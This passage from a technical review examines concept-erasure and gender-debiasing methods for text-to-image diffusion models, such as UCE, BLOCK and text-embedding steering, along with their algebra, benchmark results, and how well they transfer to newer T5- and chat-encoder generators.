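The inverse exists only if the listed states span the whole space. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which develops a sparse version of UCE, includes an extra term in the objective that guarantees that the inverse exists. In TIME, the method that UCE generalises, the extra term is a penalty $\lambda\lVert W-W_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$.

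The algebra also shows why related concepts suffer. With this penalty, one edited concept $c$ and an empty preservation list, the output for any other token state $x$ changes by

$$\frac{c\cdot x}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda}\,W_{\text{old}}(c^*-c).$$

Suppose we edit "doctor" to become "female doctor", all states have length 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. "Doctor" gets 91% of the intended change. If "teacher" has a cosine of 0.7 with "doctor", it gets 64% of the same change. Gandikota and colleagues warn that TIME has this side effect. Adding "teacher" to the preservation list reduces its share to 10%, while "doctor" still gets 85%, but professions left off the list do not get this protection.

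When a concept takes several tokens, UCE edits only the last one. The states of later tokens in the prompt change only to the extent that they resemble that last token's state.

To reduce gender bias, UCE replaces a profession's state with that state plus adjustable amounts of attributes such as "male" and "female". It generates sample images and changes the amounts until each gender's share is within five percentage points of its target. It then moves the profession to the preservation list so that later edits don't undo the result.

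In the original tests, UCE erased ten kinds of object one at a time. On average, a classifier's accuracy on the erased object fell from 78.2% to 2.6%, while its accuracy on the other nine rose from 78.2% to 79.8%, even without a preservation list. But the objects, which included French horns, golf balls and churches, have little in common, so the test doesn't show whether erasing one object damages similar ones, such as trumpets when French horns are erased.

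The gender edit lowered the average deviation from an even split across 35 professions from 0.67 to 0.22. For a typical profession, this means the share of images showing the more common gender fell from about 84% to 61%. Biases can also come from combinations of words. The unedited model produced male figures in 50% of images for "person" but 88% for "successful person", and editing a list of professions doesn't address that bias.

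Erasing enough concepts at once also damages images of other things. Erasing 100 artists lowered the score for how well images matched ordinary captions from 31.32 to 30.08. Erasing 500 lowered it to 21.06, even though the preservation list contained the other 500 artists in the test.

Later comparisons are less favourable to UCE. Yoon and colleagues found that GPT-4o still recognised Van Gogh in 95% of images after UCE was used to erase him, the same share as before the edit. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) tested six professions on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and found that with UCE, its measure of gender imbalance rose from 0.85 to 0.90.

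Prompt wording may be part of the explanation. Kim and colleagues used prompts such as "Photo portrait of a doctor, a person". The words before "doctor" affect its token state, and the states of later words can also carry information about "doctor". An update fitted to other token states may not transfer well to these prompts, though neither study tests this.

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) compared UCE with its own method, BLOCK, on two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. BLOCK replaces the layer between the text encoder and the image network with a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but reproduces a layer's output from that layer's input. BLOCK finds the entries that are active for the concept's tokens and redirects them to produce the output for an empty token. The table gives percentages of images, and the figures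 for no edit are averages over all objects.

| Generator | Edit | Target object not recognised | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | none | 5.7 | 94.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | UCE | 84.5 | 82.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | BLOCK | 68.0 | 93.0 |
| Flux | none | 4.7 | 95.3 |
| Flux | UCE | 87.5 | 82.3 |
| Flux | BLOCK | 93.2 | 96.6 |

UCE removed most of the targets, but it lowered scores on other objects by about 12 or 13 points, a drop that had not appeared in the 2023 test. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, BLOCK preserved the other objects but removed fewer of the targets.

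For artistic styles on Flux, the classifier failed to find the target style in 67.4% of images after UCE and in 68.2% of unedited images, so this measure shows no effect from UCE.

Suppressing a concept for ordinary prompts doesn't show that the generator has lost it.

The same kind of algebra can edit the text encoder itself. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) changes weights in several of the encoder's layers, working from shallow to deep. Later layers receive the altered states, so the change can spread to other tokens before the encoder's output reaches the generator.

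### Steering the text while the image forms

All these edits set the text input or the weights before generation begins. Kim and colleagues instead adjust the text input in response to the image as it forms. Their method, Text Embedding Steering, adds a vector $\Delta e$ to the prompt's embedding and updates $\Delta e$ during part of the denoising process.

At each of these steps, the generator estimates the finished image, and CLIP compares the estimate with "a male person" and "a female person". The method has already assigned each image a gender, following a target distribution such as an even split, and it changes $\Delta e$ to favour that gender. Two other loss terms keep the image close to the original prompt and $\Delta e$ small.

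On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the measure of gender imbalance fell from 0.85 to 0.26, compared with 0.43 for the projection of Chuang and colleagues. A separate face classifier labelled the images, so the method couldn't succeed merely by exploiting how CLIP classifies images. The match between images and prompts barely changed, at 30.08 compared with 29.90.

In a separate run, a single early update barely changed the imbalance (0.81 compared with 0.82), while repeated updates without the early one reduced it to 0.29. We therefore learn little from this success about whether gender is one direction in the token states. The method computes a new change for each image and chooses that image's gender in advance, whereas a fixed edit has to produce a balanced mix from random noise alone.

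### CLIP's place in current generators

The SAE edit works on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 because all three use a CLIP-type text encoder. SDXL has two such encoders, and Wu and colleagues edited only the larger one, so the other still passed the unedited embedding of the prompt to the image generator.

Newer diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux use T5, a language model, alongside CLIP, so editing CLIP's states does not change T5's representation of the concept. These generators also receive text both as token states and as a single pooled vector. Kumar and colleagues found that they had to edit both to suppress a concept effectively.

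In earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, the token states stay fixed throughout generation, so the new weights receive the same vectors that UCE used to compute them. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux update the text states at every layer, together with the image, so the weights in deeper layers may receive quite different vectors from those used to fit the edit.

Some generators have moved further from CLIP. Infinity, which predicts an image piece by piece instead of removing noise, encodes its prompts with Flan-T5, a version of T5. *InGuard* runs on five recent models: Z-Image-Turbo, Qwen-Image-2512, HunyuanImage-2.1, FLUX.2-klein and InternVL-U. Its projection has to skip system prompts and chat-format markers. CLIP uses neither, which suggests that at least some of these models encode the prompt with chat-style language models.

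Projection can still work in such systems, because it needs only token states and a set of phrases that describe the concept. Yoon and colleagues also ran SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 3, where a score for how faithfully images followed ordinary captions fell only from 0.884 to 0.872. But the concept's span has to be computed from the new encoder's states. An SAE or a gender direction learned from CLIP's states does not apply to the states of T5 or a chat model, so someone would have to learn it again and test it on the new generator.
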